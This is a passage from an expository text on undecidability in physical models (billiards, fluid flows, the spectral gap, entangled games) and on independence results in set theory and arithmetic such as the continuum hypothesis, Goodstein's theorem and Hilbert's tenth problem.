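A program can simulate any Turing machine one step at a time, but no program can decide, for every machine, whether it will ever halt. Physicists and mathematicians have found that some models of billiard balls, liquids and magnets are similar, in that each step can be computed but the long-run behaviour cannot always be predicted. They take a type of model already used in physics and choose its details so that it simulates a universal Turing machine. They also choose an event, such as a ball entering a certain corner of a table, that happens exactly when the machine halts. This reduces the halting problem to predicting the event, so no program can always tell whether the event will happen.

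### A particle among mirrors

Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, applied this method to a single moving particle. He first turned the configuration of a Turing machine into a point in a square. The tape is a row of 0s and 1s, endless in both directions, with a dot at the head's position and a few digits next to the dot that encode the machine's internal state. The digits to the right of the dot give one coordinate of the point, and the digits to the left give the other.

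Each step of the machine changes a few digits near the dot and moves the dot one place. Changing those digits moves the point to a different part of the square. Moving the dot stretches the square in one direction and squeezes it in the other. Moore called rules of this kind generalised shifts. One of his examples uses three digits at a time. In the row ...0001.1000..., those digits are 1.10. The rule replaces them with 0.11 and moves every digit one place to the left, which gives ...0001.1000... again, so this point never moves.

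To implement such a rule physically, Moore let a particle fly upwards through a flat window at constant speed. The point where it crosses the window represents the machine's current configuration. Mirrors above the window send the particle back around to approach it again from below, and pairs of parabolic mirrors with a common focus spread parallel paths apart or draw them together. Since a machine has a finite rule table, finitely many mirrors are enough. Moore added that a smooth force field could replace the mirrors.

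The machine's halting state corresponds to certain digits next to the dot, and so to one block of the window. The particle crosses that block if and only if the machine halts. So no program can tell, for every starting point, whether the particle will ever reach that block, even if the starting coordinates are fractions we know exactly. Nor can any program tell, for every starting point, whether the particle will ever return to that point and repeat its path.

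Moore's particle needs three dimensions. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (2025) obtains the same result for a ball on a flat table of finite size, with walls made of finitely many smooth pieces. One table works for all programs because it simulates a universal machine and the ball's starting point encodes the program. If the program halts, the ball enters a corridor that leads to a halting region. Otherwise, the ball travels round the table forever and its path never closes.

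### Chaos and undecidability

People often confuse undecidability with chaos, which also makes simple systems hard to predict. Moore compared the two using a standard chaotic rule that moves every digit of a point's position one place to the left at each step. The digits to the right of the dot give the position in one direction. If we know only the first 20 of them, we know nothing about the point's position in that direction after 20 steps. Each further step of prediction needs about one more digit of the starting data.

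With exact data, however, this chaotic system is easy to predict. The digit in fifth place after a million steps is the one that began in place 1,000,005, so we can look it up. Long-run questions are easy too. For example, a point returns to its starting position exactly when its digits repeat in a cycle.

In Moore's machine-like systems, errors typically grow more slowly than in chaotic ones, because the dot moves both left and right and some of the stretching cancels out. In his simulated example, the number of digits lost grew roughly as the square root of the number of steps. Chaos limits prediction from imprecise data, but in these systems no general method can determine even from exact data whether the particle will ever reach the halting block, and a particle that hasn't reached it after a billion steps still might. Moore also showed that no program can decide which generalised shifts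 are chaotic.

### Fluids

In the early 1990s Moore asked whether a moving fluid could compute. Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, answered with a flow that obeys the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. The flow is steady, meaning that the velocity at each point never changes. For any Turing machine, input and finite piece of output, we can calculate a starting point and a region such that a particle drifting from that point enters the region exactly when the machine halts with that output. *Looking at Euler flows through a contact mirror* (2021) adds flows in which no program can tell whether a particle will ever return to its starting point.

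Cardona and colleagues' flow fills a three-dimensional sphere, a closed space with no walls, in which they adjusted the distances between points to suit the construction. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) removes some of this artificiality by describing a computing flow in ordinary, infinite three-dimensional space. *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021) covers flows that change over time, but in a curved space that may have as many as about 10^35 dimensions.

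Viscosity, the friction in real fluids, makes the flow of Cardona and colleagues die away, so a speck completes only finitely many steps of the computation. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025) avoids this with flows that friction doesn't slow. The Navier–Stokes equations add a friction term to the Euler equations, equal to the viscosity multiplied by a quantity that is zero everywhere in these flows, so the same flow solves the equations at every viscosity. These flows again exist in specially curved spaces. It is an open question whether a viscous flow that changes over time can also simulate every Turing machine.

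### The spectral gap

The best-known result of this kind concerns the spectral gap, a property that physicists measure and calculate for real materials. In a quantum system of finite size, the spectral gap is the difference λ₁ − λ₀ between the energy of the ground state, λ₀, which is the lowest possible, and the next energy level, λ₁. A model is gapped if it has a single ground state and the gap stays above some fixed positive amount however large the system grows. It is gapless if, as the system grows, the energy levels approach a continuous range that starts at the ground state energy. In gapped materials, distant parts are only weakly correlated at low temperatures, and when a gap closes the material can change phase.

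*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) considers an L × L grid of identical particles, each with d possible states. Each particle interacts only with its neighbours, and the interaction is the same everywhere, so three finite tables of numbers describe the model at every size. The paper proves that no program can always tell from the tables whether the model is gapped or gapless, even if the model is guaranteed to have either a gap of at least 1 or a continuous range of energy levels.

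A ground state doesn't change with time, so it can't run a program in the usual way. Cubitt and colleagues used an idea of Richard Feynman's, in which one quantum state combines every moment of a computation:

(1/√T) × (|0⟩|ψ₀⟩ + |1⟩|ψ₁⟩ + ... + |T−1⟩|ψ_{T−1}⟩)

|ψ_t⟩ is the machine's state at step t, and |t⟩ is the clock reading attached to it. Interactions between neighbours add energy wherever one state doesn't follow correctly from the one before, so the correct history has the lowest energy. The tables have a fixed size, so Cubitt and colleagues wrote the digits of the machine's input n into one angle in them. The computation starts with a quantum procedure that reads the angle and writes n on the tape.

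They then gave the halting state extra energy, so that a history in which the machine halts has higher energy. This increase shrinks roughly as 1/T², where T is the length of the history, so one copy of the machine makes almost no difference in a large system. The grid must contain many copies, with tapes of every length, because nobody knows in advance how much tape the machine needs.

Cubitt and colleagues solved this problem with square tiles whose marked edges must match where they touch. In 1971 Raphael Robinson published a set of such tiles that can cover an infinite floor, but only in a pattern that never repeats. The pattern contains squares of side 4, 16, 64 and every higher power of 4, each size recurring at regular intervals. Cubitt and colleagues made each type of tile a possible state of a particle, with mismatched neighbours adding energy, and placed a copy of the machine along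 one edge of every square. If the machine halts, every large enough square adds its small amount of energy. The number of such squares grows with the area of the grid, so the total energy grows without limit. If the machine never halts, no square adds this energy. A mismatch might stop some copies from halting, but it adds more energy than it saves.

The last step turns this energy difference into a gap. Each particle gets one extra state, and the system has energy 0 if every particle is in that state. The computing part gets an extra layer that is gapless by itself. The energy levels of the combined system are 0, the sums of a level of the computing part and a level of the gapless layer, and others that are all at least 1. If the machine halts, the sums are all at least 1 too, so there is a gap of at least 1 above the level 0. If it never halts, the sums form a continuous range starting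 at or below 0, so the model is gapless.

If the machine does halt, but only after using a great deal of tape, the grid looks gapless at small sizes until, at some threshold size, a gap of 1 appears. No program can calculate this threshold for every model, so physicists can't in general find out how an infinite system behaves by studying larger and larger finite ones. Cubitt and colleagues also showed that, for any consistent formal theory of mathematics, some model has a gap whose existence the theory can neither prove nor refute. They couldn't say which model, or whether any famous open question about gaps is undecidable in this way.

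### Chains of particles

Many problems about materials are easier in one dimension, and fast algorithms exist for gapped chains of particles. Tiling is easier too, because once a tile appears twice along a line, the stretch between the two appearances can repeat forever, so no set of tiles forces a non-repeating pattern. Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues (2018) therefore needed a substitute for Robinson's squares in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension*.

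They gave the particles a marker state that divides the chain into segments, each containing a copy of the machine. This time, a copy adds energy if it runs out of tape before halting. Each segment also lowers the energy by an amount that shrinks so fast with the segment's length that it is always less than the energy added by a copy that doesn't halt. If the machine halts, the lowest-energy arrangement has as many segments as possible, each just long enough for the machine to finish. Their reductions add up without limit as the chain grows, which pulls the continuous range of levels below 0 and makes the chain gapless. If the machine never halts, no segment lowers the energy overall, and the chain has a gap of at least 1.

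Halting therefore has the opposite effect on the chain from the one it has on the grid. A simulation of such a chain might show a simple ground state and a steady gap at every length anyone could test, and the gap might still vanish in a longer chain. The fast algorithms work only if there is a gap, and no program can determine for every chain whether there is one.

Both proofs use finite systems with edges, and edges can have low-energy states of their own. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, defined the gap directly for an infinite system, as the least energy a local disturbance can add to the ground state. They proved that this gap is undecidable too. They also gave an algorithm that computes upper bounds as close to the true gap as we like, so it can confirm that a gap is below 1, for example. No algorithm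 can compute lower bounds that always converge to the true gap.

Xu and colleagues applied their algorithm to a model of magnetism on the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that touch at their corners. Simulations published in 2011 indicated that this model has a gap, while others published in 2017 indicated that it doesn't. The algorithm gave a proof that any gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbours. Unlike the simulation results, this bound is guaranteed for the infinite system, but it doesn't settle whether there is a gap.

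### Heat and entangled players

Most isolated quantum systems settle into thermal equilibrium, but some never do. In 2021 Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto proved that no program can always determine which. They designed chains of particles that simulate a universal Turing machine and reach equilibrium or not depending on whether the machine halts. Each particle interacts only with its neighbours, and every chain starts from the same simple state. *The Complexity of Thermalization in Finite Quantum Systems* (2025) studies how much computation is needed to answer the question for finite systems.

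Undecidability also arises outside the study of materials, in entanglement, which correlates separated quantum particles. In a nonlocal game, a referee questions two players who cooperate but can't communicate, although they may share entangled particles. *MIP\*=RE* (Ji et al., 2020) shows how to turn any Turing machine into a game whose best winning probability is 1 if the machine halts and below one half if it doesn't. So no program can estimate the best probability for every game, even roughly. The proof also showed that the mathematical description of entanglement it uses gives a different best probability for some game than a second standard description, long suspected to be equivalent. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) proves that no program can make the estimate for every game under the second description either.

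### Infinite size, exact numbers and noise

None of these results applies directly to a finite object with imprecise properties. A bounded billiard table can simulate an unlimited tape only by storing it in the digits of the ball's position, and a real ball's position has only a few dozen meaningful binary digits. The models with undecidable gaps store their input in the digits of an angle, so a tiny change to the angle can change the program and open or close the gap.

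The models' interactions are also very unusual. Cubitt and colleagues call the models highly artificial and say that any estimate of d, the number of states per particle, would involve large exponentials. But physicists have completely solved the gap problem for one simple class of chains whose particles have two states each. Nobody knows whether the problem becomes decidable for all systems below some value of d.

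*Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) shows that a small change to the energy penalties in Bausch and colleagues' chain makes its gap problem decidable. Bausch and colleagues had expected the undecidability to survive such changes. In the original chain, the energy penalty for each marker exactly cancels the energy its segment gains, apart from the tiny bonus. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia raised this penalty by a small amount ε, so that a segment lowers the total energy only if its bonus is larger than ε. In suitable units, the bonus for a segment of w particles is at most 1/2^(2^w). If ε is 10^−100, no segment of nine or more particles lowers the energy, because 2^512 is about 10^154. A program can therefore decide the gap problem by checking the few shorter lengths. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia don't know whether a small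 change would have a similar effect on the grid, since Robinson's pattern doesn't depend on one exact cancellation.

Random disturbances can have a similar effect. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, studied simple systems in which no program can calculate long-run statistics, such as how much time a particle spends in each region. They proved that a little noise at every step makes these statistics computable, even though it makes the particle's next movements harder to predict. With noise, the probability of finding the particle in any region hardly depends, after a while, on where it started. The number of steps this takes grows only in proportion to the number of correct digits we want, so a program can follow the probabilities that far and then stop.

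Ordinary computers also contain noise and still compute reliably, because they store each bit in a component large enough to withstand it. Matter can therefore compute despite noise, but a longer tape needs more matter, and a laboratory sample contains only a finite amount.

Tachikawa (2022), in *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory*, mentions the objection that the undecidability of the gap is meaningless because a computer can calculate the properties of any finite system of quantum spins. It is true that a program can calculate the energy levels of any one sample from a finite matrix. But the number of rows in the matrix at least doubles with each added particle, so no computer could store the matrix for a few hundred particles. Physicists also study small systems to learn about larger ones, and the theorem shows that no general method of doing this can always work.

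If someone could build a piece of Cubitt and colleagues' grid, it would have definite energy levels, like any other magnet. If the piece were below the threshold size, its levels would look gapless, and measuring them would not reveal that a larger piece has a gap.

### A theory of everything and a simulated universe

David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that such results "place major limitations on what we humans can come up with". Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) go much further in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They assume that a final theory of physics would be a formal theory whose axioms generate everything, including space and time, by calculation. Because of Gödel's theorem and related results, the theory would then be unable to derive some truths about the universe.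 They conclude that no purely algorithmic theory of everything is possible and that we can't be living in a simulation, because a simulation is an algorithm. They hold that only non-algorithmic understanding can reach those truths, an idea close to Penrose's argument about human minds.

The conclusion about simulation doesn't follow. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), a reply to the paper, objects that undecidability limits what we can know about a process, not whether the process can run. For example, any laptop can run Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a simple rule, but no program can decide, for every starting pattern, whether all the cells will eventually die. Creatures that evolved inside the game would face undecidable questions about their own future even though they lived in a simulation.

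To show that no computer could simulate the universe, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process whose next state no program can calculate, which would amount to hypercomputation. The undecidable models in physics don't provide one, because their designers made them carry out the steps of a program.

Their claim about a theory of everything depends on what the phrase means. Physicists usually mean a complete set of basic laws, which could be finite and correct even if no algorithm could work out all their consequences. The three tables for Cubitt and colleagues' grid, for example, describe the model completely, yet no program can always tell from them whether the model has a gap. If the phrase instead means an algorithm that answers every question about the laws' consequences, no such theory is possible for laws that allow computations of unlimited length. This is a much weaker conclusion,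 and it applies to a simulated universe as much as to any other.

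## Independence proofs: ordinary mathematical questions the standard axioms do not settle

Gödel constructed his sentence to be unprovable, and Cubitt and colleagues designed their grid of particles to encode a program. Mathematicians have also found independent statements while working on questions that interested them for other reasons. Most of these statements concern infinite sets. A few concern whole numbers, and proving them requires axioms stronger than PA or, occasionally, stronger than ZFC.

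### The continuum hypothesis

Two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members. In 1874 Georg Cantor proved that no pairing matches the whole numbers with the real numbers, so infinite sets come in more than one size. The continuum hypothesis (CH) is his conjecture that no set of real numbers has a size in between. Set theorists write ℵ₀ for the size of the whole numbers and ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on for the next larger sizes, so CH is the claim that there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers.

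To show that a theory can't prove a statement, logicians look for a model of the theory (a structure in which all its axioms are true) where the statement is false. Geometers used this method in the nineteenth century to show that Euclid's other axioms don't imply his axiom about parallel lines.

Gödel found a model of ZFC in which CH is true. Set theorists picture sets as appearing in stages, where each stage contains every subset of the one before and the stages continue along the ordinals. Gödel's universe, L, adds at each stage only the subsets that a formula can define from the sets already present. A formula is a finite string of symbols, so a countable stage (one no larger than the set of whole numbers) has only countably many definable subsets. Every real number in L appears at one of the ℵ₁ countable stages, so L has only ℵ₁ real numbers, as CH requires. ZFC therefore can't refute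 CH.

Paul Cohen proved the other half in 1963 using a method called forcing. We start with a countable model M of ZFC and add ℵ₂ new real numbers, each an infinite row of 0s and 1s. M contains none of the complete new rows, but it contains every finite piece of information about them, such as "the fifth digit of row 7 is 0". We then consider every requirement on the rows that M can describe and that we can still meet no matter which finitely many digits we have already fixed. For each real number r in M, "row 7 differs somewhere from r" is one such requirement, and "rows 7 and 8 differ somewhere" is another. Because M is countable, there are only countably many of these requirements, so we can meet them one after another by fixing finitely many more digits each time. The finished rows differ from each other and from every real number in M.

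Cohen then showed that ZFC holds in the smallest model containing M and the rows. He proved that each fact about the larger model is guaranteed, or "forced", by some finite piece of information, and that a formula evaluated in M determines which pieces force a given fact. He also checked that the new sets don't include a pairing between M's ℵ₁ and its ℵ₂. The larger model therefore has at least ℵ₂ real numbers, so CH is false in it, and ZFC can't prove CH. Both halves of the independence proof assume that ZFC is consistent.

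*Generalizing Gödel's Constructible Universe* (Woodin 2018) describes forcing as a way of finding "blueprints" for larger models inside a given model. Every model of ZFC contains one blueprint for a larger model where the continuum hypothesis (CH) is true and another for one where it is false. *Is the dream solution of the continuum hypothesis attainable?* (Hamkins 2012) compares CH to a light switch that set theorists can turn on and off by moving to ever larger models. *Martin's Maximum++ implies Woodin's Axiom (\*)* (Asperó and Schindler 2019) points out that the number of real numbers, which is ℵ₁ if CH is true, can also be ℵ₂, ℵ₁₅₅ or many other sizes.

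### Algebra and machine learning

Independence proofs spread from set theory to questions that don't mention the sizes of sets. One concerns abelian groups, which are collections with an addition that obeys the usual rules. A group is free if it has a set of basic elements from which we can build every element in exactly one way by adding and subtracting, as we can reach any point of a square grid by steps along its two directions. If a larger group maps onto a free group A, preserving addition, and the elements that map to 0 form a copy of the integers, then the larger group contains an exact copy of A that the map carries back onto A. J. H. C. Whitehead asked whether only free groups have this property.

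Every countable Whitehead group is free. In 1974 Saharon Shelah proved that ZFC can't settle whether this holds for all Whitehead groups. If every set belongs to L, they are all free, but other axioms consistent with ZFC imply that at least one is not. Woodin lists further independent problems from analysis, measure theory and the study of operators. All of them, like CH, concern arbitrary sets of real numbers or objects of similar size.

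A case from the theory of machine learning drew wide attention when a journal published it in January 2019. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, explains the motivating example, in which a website must use a sample of its visitors to choose which advertisement to show, without knowing how likely each kind of visitor is. In the abstract version, a learner sees finitely many points between 0 and 1, drawn at random from an unknown distribution that gives all its weight to a countable set of points. The learner must return a finite set that captures nearly as much of the probability as any finite set can.

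Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017), in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, turned this into a game. Alice receives a finite set S of points and sends Bob some of them. She wins if Bob replies with a finite set that contains all of S. A learner exists exactly when some fixed number of points is enough for Alice to win, however large S is.

If the points are whole numbers, Alice sends the largest, say 50, and Bob replies with every number from 0 to 50. If there are ℵ₁ points, sending two is enough. We can order the points so that each has only countably many before it, and fix in advance a numbering 0, 1, 2, ... of the points before each one. Alice sends z, the last point of S in this order, and the point of S with the highest number in z's numbering. Bob replies with z and every point up to that number in z's numbering. Ben-David and colleagues proved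 that sending k points is enough if and only if there are fewer than ℵ_k points in total.

The learner therefore exists exactly when there are fewer than ℵ_ω real numbers, where ℵ_ω is the first size larger than all of ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. ZFC doesn't settle whether this is so. CH guarantees a learner, but a learner also exists if there are ℵ₂ or ℵ₁₅₅ real numbers, so the learner's existence isn't equivalent to CH.

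The result has little bearing on machine learning in practice. Ben-David and colleagues allow that the case may not arise there, but they conclude that the general definition of learnability depends on which model of set theory we assume. Hart objects that their learners are arbitrary functions that no recognisable algorithm computes. He proves that no model of ZFC contains a learner that is Borel measurable, a mild condition that rules out the most irregular functions. He would call this kind of learning impossible. He also notes that if we labelled the visitors with fractions, which are countable, Alice would need to send only one point.

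*Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) avoids some of this difficulty by encoding the halting problem and the consistency of formal theories in classes of functions that a program can construct. For several standard definitions of learning, no program can decide which classes are learnable. This result is closer to Rice's theorem than to the independence of the continuum hypothesis.

### Whole-number statements that PA cannot prove

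In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved a theorem about sequences that can start from any whole number. To build one, we write the starting number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way, until no number larger than 2 appears. We then replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1. Next we write the result in the same way with powers of 3, replace every 3 with 4 and subtract 1, and so on. The sequence that starts from 3 reaches 0 after five steps.

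| Step | Number in the current base | After raising the base | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 1 | 3 + 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

From the third step on, the number is smaller than the base, so raising the base changes nothing.

Starting from 4, which is 2², the first step gives 3³ − 1 = 26. In base 3 this is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, so the next step gives 2·4² + 2·4 + 2 − 1 = 41. The sequence continues with 60, 83 and 109, and it keeps growing for an enormous number of steps. It eventually reaches 0 after 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 3 steps, a number with about 121 million digits.

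Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. If we replace the base with the ordinal ω at each step, 4 becomes ω^ω, 26 becomes 2ω² + 2ω + 2, and 41 becomes 2ω² + 2ω + 1 (with the coefficients written first, as in ordinary algebra). Raising the base leaves the ordinal unchanged, and subtracting 1 always lowers it. A descending sequence of ordinals can't go on forever, so the original sequence must reach 0.

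ZFC can carry out this proof. PA can prove that the sequence from any particular number ends, but in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that it can't prove this for all numbers at once. The proof of Goodstein's theorem uses the same ordinals as Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent. If PA could prove Goodstein's theorem, it could also prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

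Five years earlier, Paris and Leo Harrington had found an example in combinatorics. Among any six people, some three all know each other or some three are all strangers. Ramsey's theorem generalises this. Suppose we colour every group of n numbers from 1, 2, ..., N with one of k colours. If N is large enough, there is always a set of at least m numbers whose groups of n all have the same colour. PA proves this. Paris and Harrington added the condition that the set must have at least as many members as its smallest number, so {3, 7, 12} is acceptable but {5, 8, 9} isn't. The strengthened theorem is still true, and ZFC proves it, but PA can't. The N it requires grows faster than any function computed by a program that PA can prove always halts.

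### Finite statements that need more than ZFC

A large cardinal is an infinite set so big that ZFC can't prove that any such set exists. Axioms asserting that one exists typically imply that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC can't prove, by the second incompleteness theorem. The logician Harvey Friedman has spent decades looking for natural statements about finite objects whose proofs need large cardinals.

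In 1998, the *Annals of Mathematics* published Friedman's proofs of a group of statements about rules that assign to each finite set of k-tuples of whole numbers a function from that set to itself. If a rule meets a certain condition on how the functions change as the set grows, then one of the functions behaves simply on a large grid inside its set. Friedman proved this using large cardinals and showed that it implies the consistency of ZFC, so ZFC can't prove it if ZFC is consistent.

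Friedman has since announced simpler statements, including some about highly symmetric sets of points with fractional coordinates, and several are equivalent to checkable universal statements. He has circulated his proofs mainly as manuscripts, one of them book-length, so they have had less scrutiny than the 1998 paper. The remaining doubt about all of this work is how natural the statements are, since Friedman searched for them and mathematicians in other fields were not already trying to prove them. Logicians have used one such statement to build a fairly small program that never halts if ZFC with certain large cardinals is consistent, although ZFC can't prove that it never halts.

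### Polynomial equations

Polynomial equations are part of ordinary mathematics. Hilbert's tenth problem, from his 1900 list, asked for a method of telling whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. The theorem that Matiyasevich completed in 1970 shows that no program can do this for every equation, because an equation can encode whether a program halts.

The encoding has to describe a run of any length with a fixed number of unknowns, so it packs the whole record of the run into the digits of a few huge numbers. The conditions for a correct record then become equations, and Brossard shows how to merge them into one, since a² + b² = 0 exactly when a = 0 and b = 0. But packing numbers into digits requires powers such as 2^n, where n is unknown, and a polynomial allows only fixed exponents. In 1950 Julia Robinson showed that polynomial equations can express such powers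 if they can express some relation that grows roughly that fast. Matiyasevich found such a relation using the Fibonacci numbers.

This method turns a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC into an equation. If ZFC is consistent, the equation has no solution, but ZFC can't prove that it has none.

The same question arises for other number systems, such as the numbers a + b√2 with whole a and b. Koymans and Pagano (2024) proved in *Hilbert's tenth problem via additive combinatorics* that no program can solve it for any infinite ring (a system with addition and multiplication) whose elements can all be built from a finite list by adding, subtracting and multiplying. Their strategy is to find, for each ring of a certain kind, an equation with a parameter t that has a solution in the ring exactly when t is an ordinary integer. Attaching this equation to every unknown in an ordinary problem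 restricts the unknowns to integers, so a method for the larger ring would also solve Hilbert's original problem.

Koymans and Pagano used elliptic curves of the form y² = (x − a₁)(x − a₂)(x − a₃) to find such equations. Points on a curve can be combined to make new points, and the curve's rank is the number of independent points needed to generate all the others, apart from finitely many. They needed a curve with positive rank whose rank stays the same when the points' coordinates may also involve the square root of −1. Barry Mazur and Karl Rubin had already derived the undecidability result from an unproved conjecture about elliptic curves. Koymans and Pagano avoided the conjecture by multiplying y² by a number built from four chosen primes, which guarantees a point on the curve and limits its rank. They relied on recent work on patterns among prime numbers to show that suitable primes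 exist. About two months after their preprint appeared, Levent Alpöge and three colleagues gave an independent proof.

Their theorem doesn't cover the rational numbers, because any finite list of fractions has only finitely many primes in its denominators. The survey *Undecidable problems* (2012) described the problem for rational solutions as open. Robinson had shown that no program can decide all statements about the rationals, but those statements can alternate "for every" and "there is", while the question of whether an equation has a solution uses only "there is". The same result for equations would follow if some equation picked out the whole numbers among the rationals. Jochen Koenigsmann found one that picks out the rationals that are not whole numbers, which isn't enough.

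### How common is independence?

No one has shown that any of the famous open problems of number theory is independent of ZFC, or even of PA. This is weaker evidence that the axioms settle these problems than it seems, because the methods that worked for CH can't prove them independent. L and the models that forcing produces have the same whole numbers as the models they come from, so every statement of arithmetic has the same truth value in both. Any proof of Goldbach's conjecture that assumed CH could therefore be converted into one that didn't. To prove a statement about whole numbers independent, logicians mostly have to show that it implies the consistency of the theory or describes a function that grows too fast for the theory to prove that it always has a value. A typical open problem may do neither and still be independent.

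The better evidence that independence is uncommon in number theory is that mathematicians have settled many old problems, such as Fermat's last theorem, without needing axioms that most of their colleagues reject. But they choose problems they think they can solve, so their success is weak evidence about arbitrary statements. For any given theory, Chaitin's theorem gives infinitely many true statements about complexity that the theory can't prove.

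If a universal statement is false and each of its instances can be checked by a finite calculation, ZFC, like PA, can refute it by checking a counterexample. Goldbach's conjecture is a statement of this kind, so a proof that it is independent of ZFC would also prove it.

A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZFC couldn't be carried out in ZFC, since ZFC would then prove the conjecture as well. It would need an extra assumption. The proofs that the continuum hypothesis (CH) is independent also need one, since they assume that ZFC is consistent, but that assumption doesn't settle whether CH is true. Anyone who accepted the assumption used to prove Goldbach's conjecture independent would have to accept the conjecture too.

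The argument covers the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes, because the hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that every natural number has a certain property, which we can check for each number by calculation. The argument doesn't obviously cover the Collatz conjecture, which says that if we start from any positive integer and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1, we always reach 1. A counterexample might be a number whose sequence grows forever, and computing finitely many terms wouldn't show that it does.

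The reverse holds for statements that some number with a checkable property exists. If such a statement is true, we can prove it by giving such a number, so an independent one must be false. CH concerns all sets of real numbers, so it is neither kind of statement, and no calculation could reveal a counterexample.

### Does the continuum hypothesis have an answer?

New axioms have answered questions that ZFC leaves open. In the 1920s Nikolai Luzin asked whether every projective set has a well-defined length. Projective sets are the sets of real numbers that we can obtain from simple ones by finitely many steps, each taking either a complement or the image under a continuous function. Luzin predicted that nobody would ever know, as Woodin (2010) recounts in *Strong Axioms of Infinity and the search for V*. ZFC doesn't settle the question, but the answer is yes if there are infinitely many Woodin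 cardinals. Donald Martin and John Steel proved the main step in 1985.

Woodin defends these axioms partly by predicting that nobody will find a contradiction in them within a thousand years, which anyone could refute by finding one. He argues that the best explanation for such predictions is that the axioms describe something real, so CH must be either true or false.

Gödel had hoped that large cardinals would decide CH, but Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed that forcing can change the truth value of CH while preserving the large cardinals. The axiom that every set belongs to L implies CH, but Woodin rejects this axiom because it rules out most large cardinals. He proposes a replacement, "V = Ultimate-L", meant to be compatible with all of them. It implies CH and, together with large cardinals, would settle all the questions about small infinite sets that forcing has shown to be independent.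 *Gödel's Program in Set Theory* (2024) calls it a compelling candidate but treats the search for good axioms as open.

The proposal depends on Woodin's Ultimate-L Conjecture, which is equivalent to the claim that a certain number exists, so if it is independent, it is false. In *Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture* (2024), Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke defined "exacting" cardinals and proved that the conjecture fails if ZFC is consistent with the existence of an exacting cardinal above an extendible cardinal, a well-known kind of large cardinal. Each kind seems acceptable separately, but set theorists haven't agreed that the combination is consistent.

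Other set theorists favour axioms that imply CH is false. Asperó and Schindler proved that one such axiom, Martin's Maximum++, implies another that Woodin had introduced for different reasons. Both imply that there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers. This agreement between independently motivated axioms is some evidence that they are natural, but it doesn't help decide between them and Ultimate-L.

Hamkins argues that the continuum hypothesis (CH) will never be settled in the way people hoped, by an obviously true axiom that implies CH or its negation. Set theorists have worked for decades in models where CH holds and in models where it fails, and they find both perfectly good. They would therefore stop regarding an axiom as obvious once they learned that it excluded one kind. He compares this to telling people who know Manhattan that only Brooklyn exists.

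Chris Freiling argued against the continuum hypothesis (CH) by imagining two darts thrown at the number line. Suppose we assign a countable set of real numbers f(x) to every real number x, and the darts land at x and y. Since f(x) is countable, y almost certainly misses it, and by symmetry x almost certainly misses f(y). Freiling proposed as an axiom that for every f there are x and y such that neither is in the other's set. If CH is true, however, we can order the real numbers so that only countably many come before each one. If we let f(x) contain x and everything before it, whichever of x and y comes first is in the other's set, so the axiom implies that CH is false. Many mathematicians who had found the axiom plausible changed their minds when they learned this. Those with experience of badly behaved sets objected that the argument assumes probabilities that such sets don't have.

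Hamkins argues in *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2011) that there are many equally real universes of sets, and that CH is already settled because we know in detail how it holds in some and fails in others. His argument that no obviously true new axiom will settle CH is a prediction about how set theorists will react, and they might react differently to an axiom with enough other successes. Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't show that there are many universes, since there might be a single universe that we can't identify.

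Solomon Feferman doubted that CH is a precise enough question to have an answer. In *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?* (1997), he called this a "gut feeling" based on past failures to settle CH, Lévy and Solovay's result, and the lack of any clear account of what CH is about unless sets exist independently of us. He objected mainly to the idea of an *arbitrary* subset of an infinite set. Someone can share this doubt and still accept that every statement about whole numbers is true or false, including the statement that Woodin's axioms are consistent. So the success of Woodin's prediction wouldn't show that CH has an answer.

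Feferman made his view more precise with a set theory that doesn't assume "A or not A" for statements about indefinite totalities, and conjectured that it can't prove "CH or not CH". Rathjen proved the conjecture in *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories* (2016). ZFC's logic assumes "A or not A" for every statement, so ZFC proves "CH or not CH" immediately. Rathjen's theorem will therefore persuade only people who already doubt that this logic applies to arbitrary sets.

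These positions differ over what a mathematician much better than any of us could achieve. If ZFC is consistent, even such a reasoner couldn't derive CH or its negation from ZFC. On Woodin's view, the reasoner might still discover the missing axiom and so settle CH. If Hamkins is right, it could only learn more about the various universes, and if Feferman is right, it would first have to replace the question with a clearer one.

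## A case study in small programs: the Busy Beaver numbers

Whether the continuum hypothesis has an answer depends partly on what sets are. Questions about whether a particular program stops don't have this difficulty, because the program either stops or runs forever. We can also rank these questions by program size and look for the smallest program for which nobody can settle the question.

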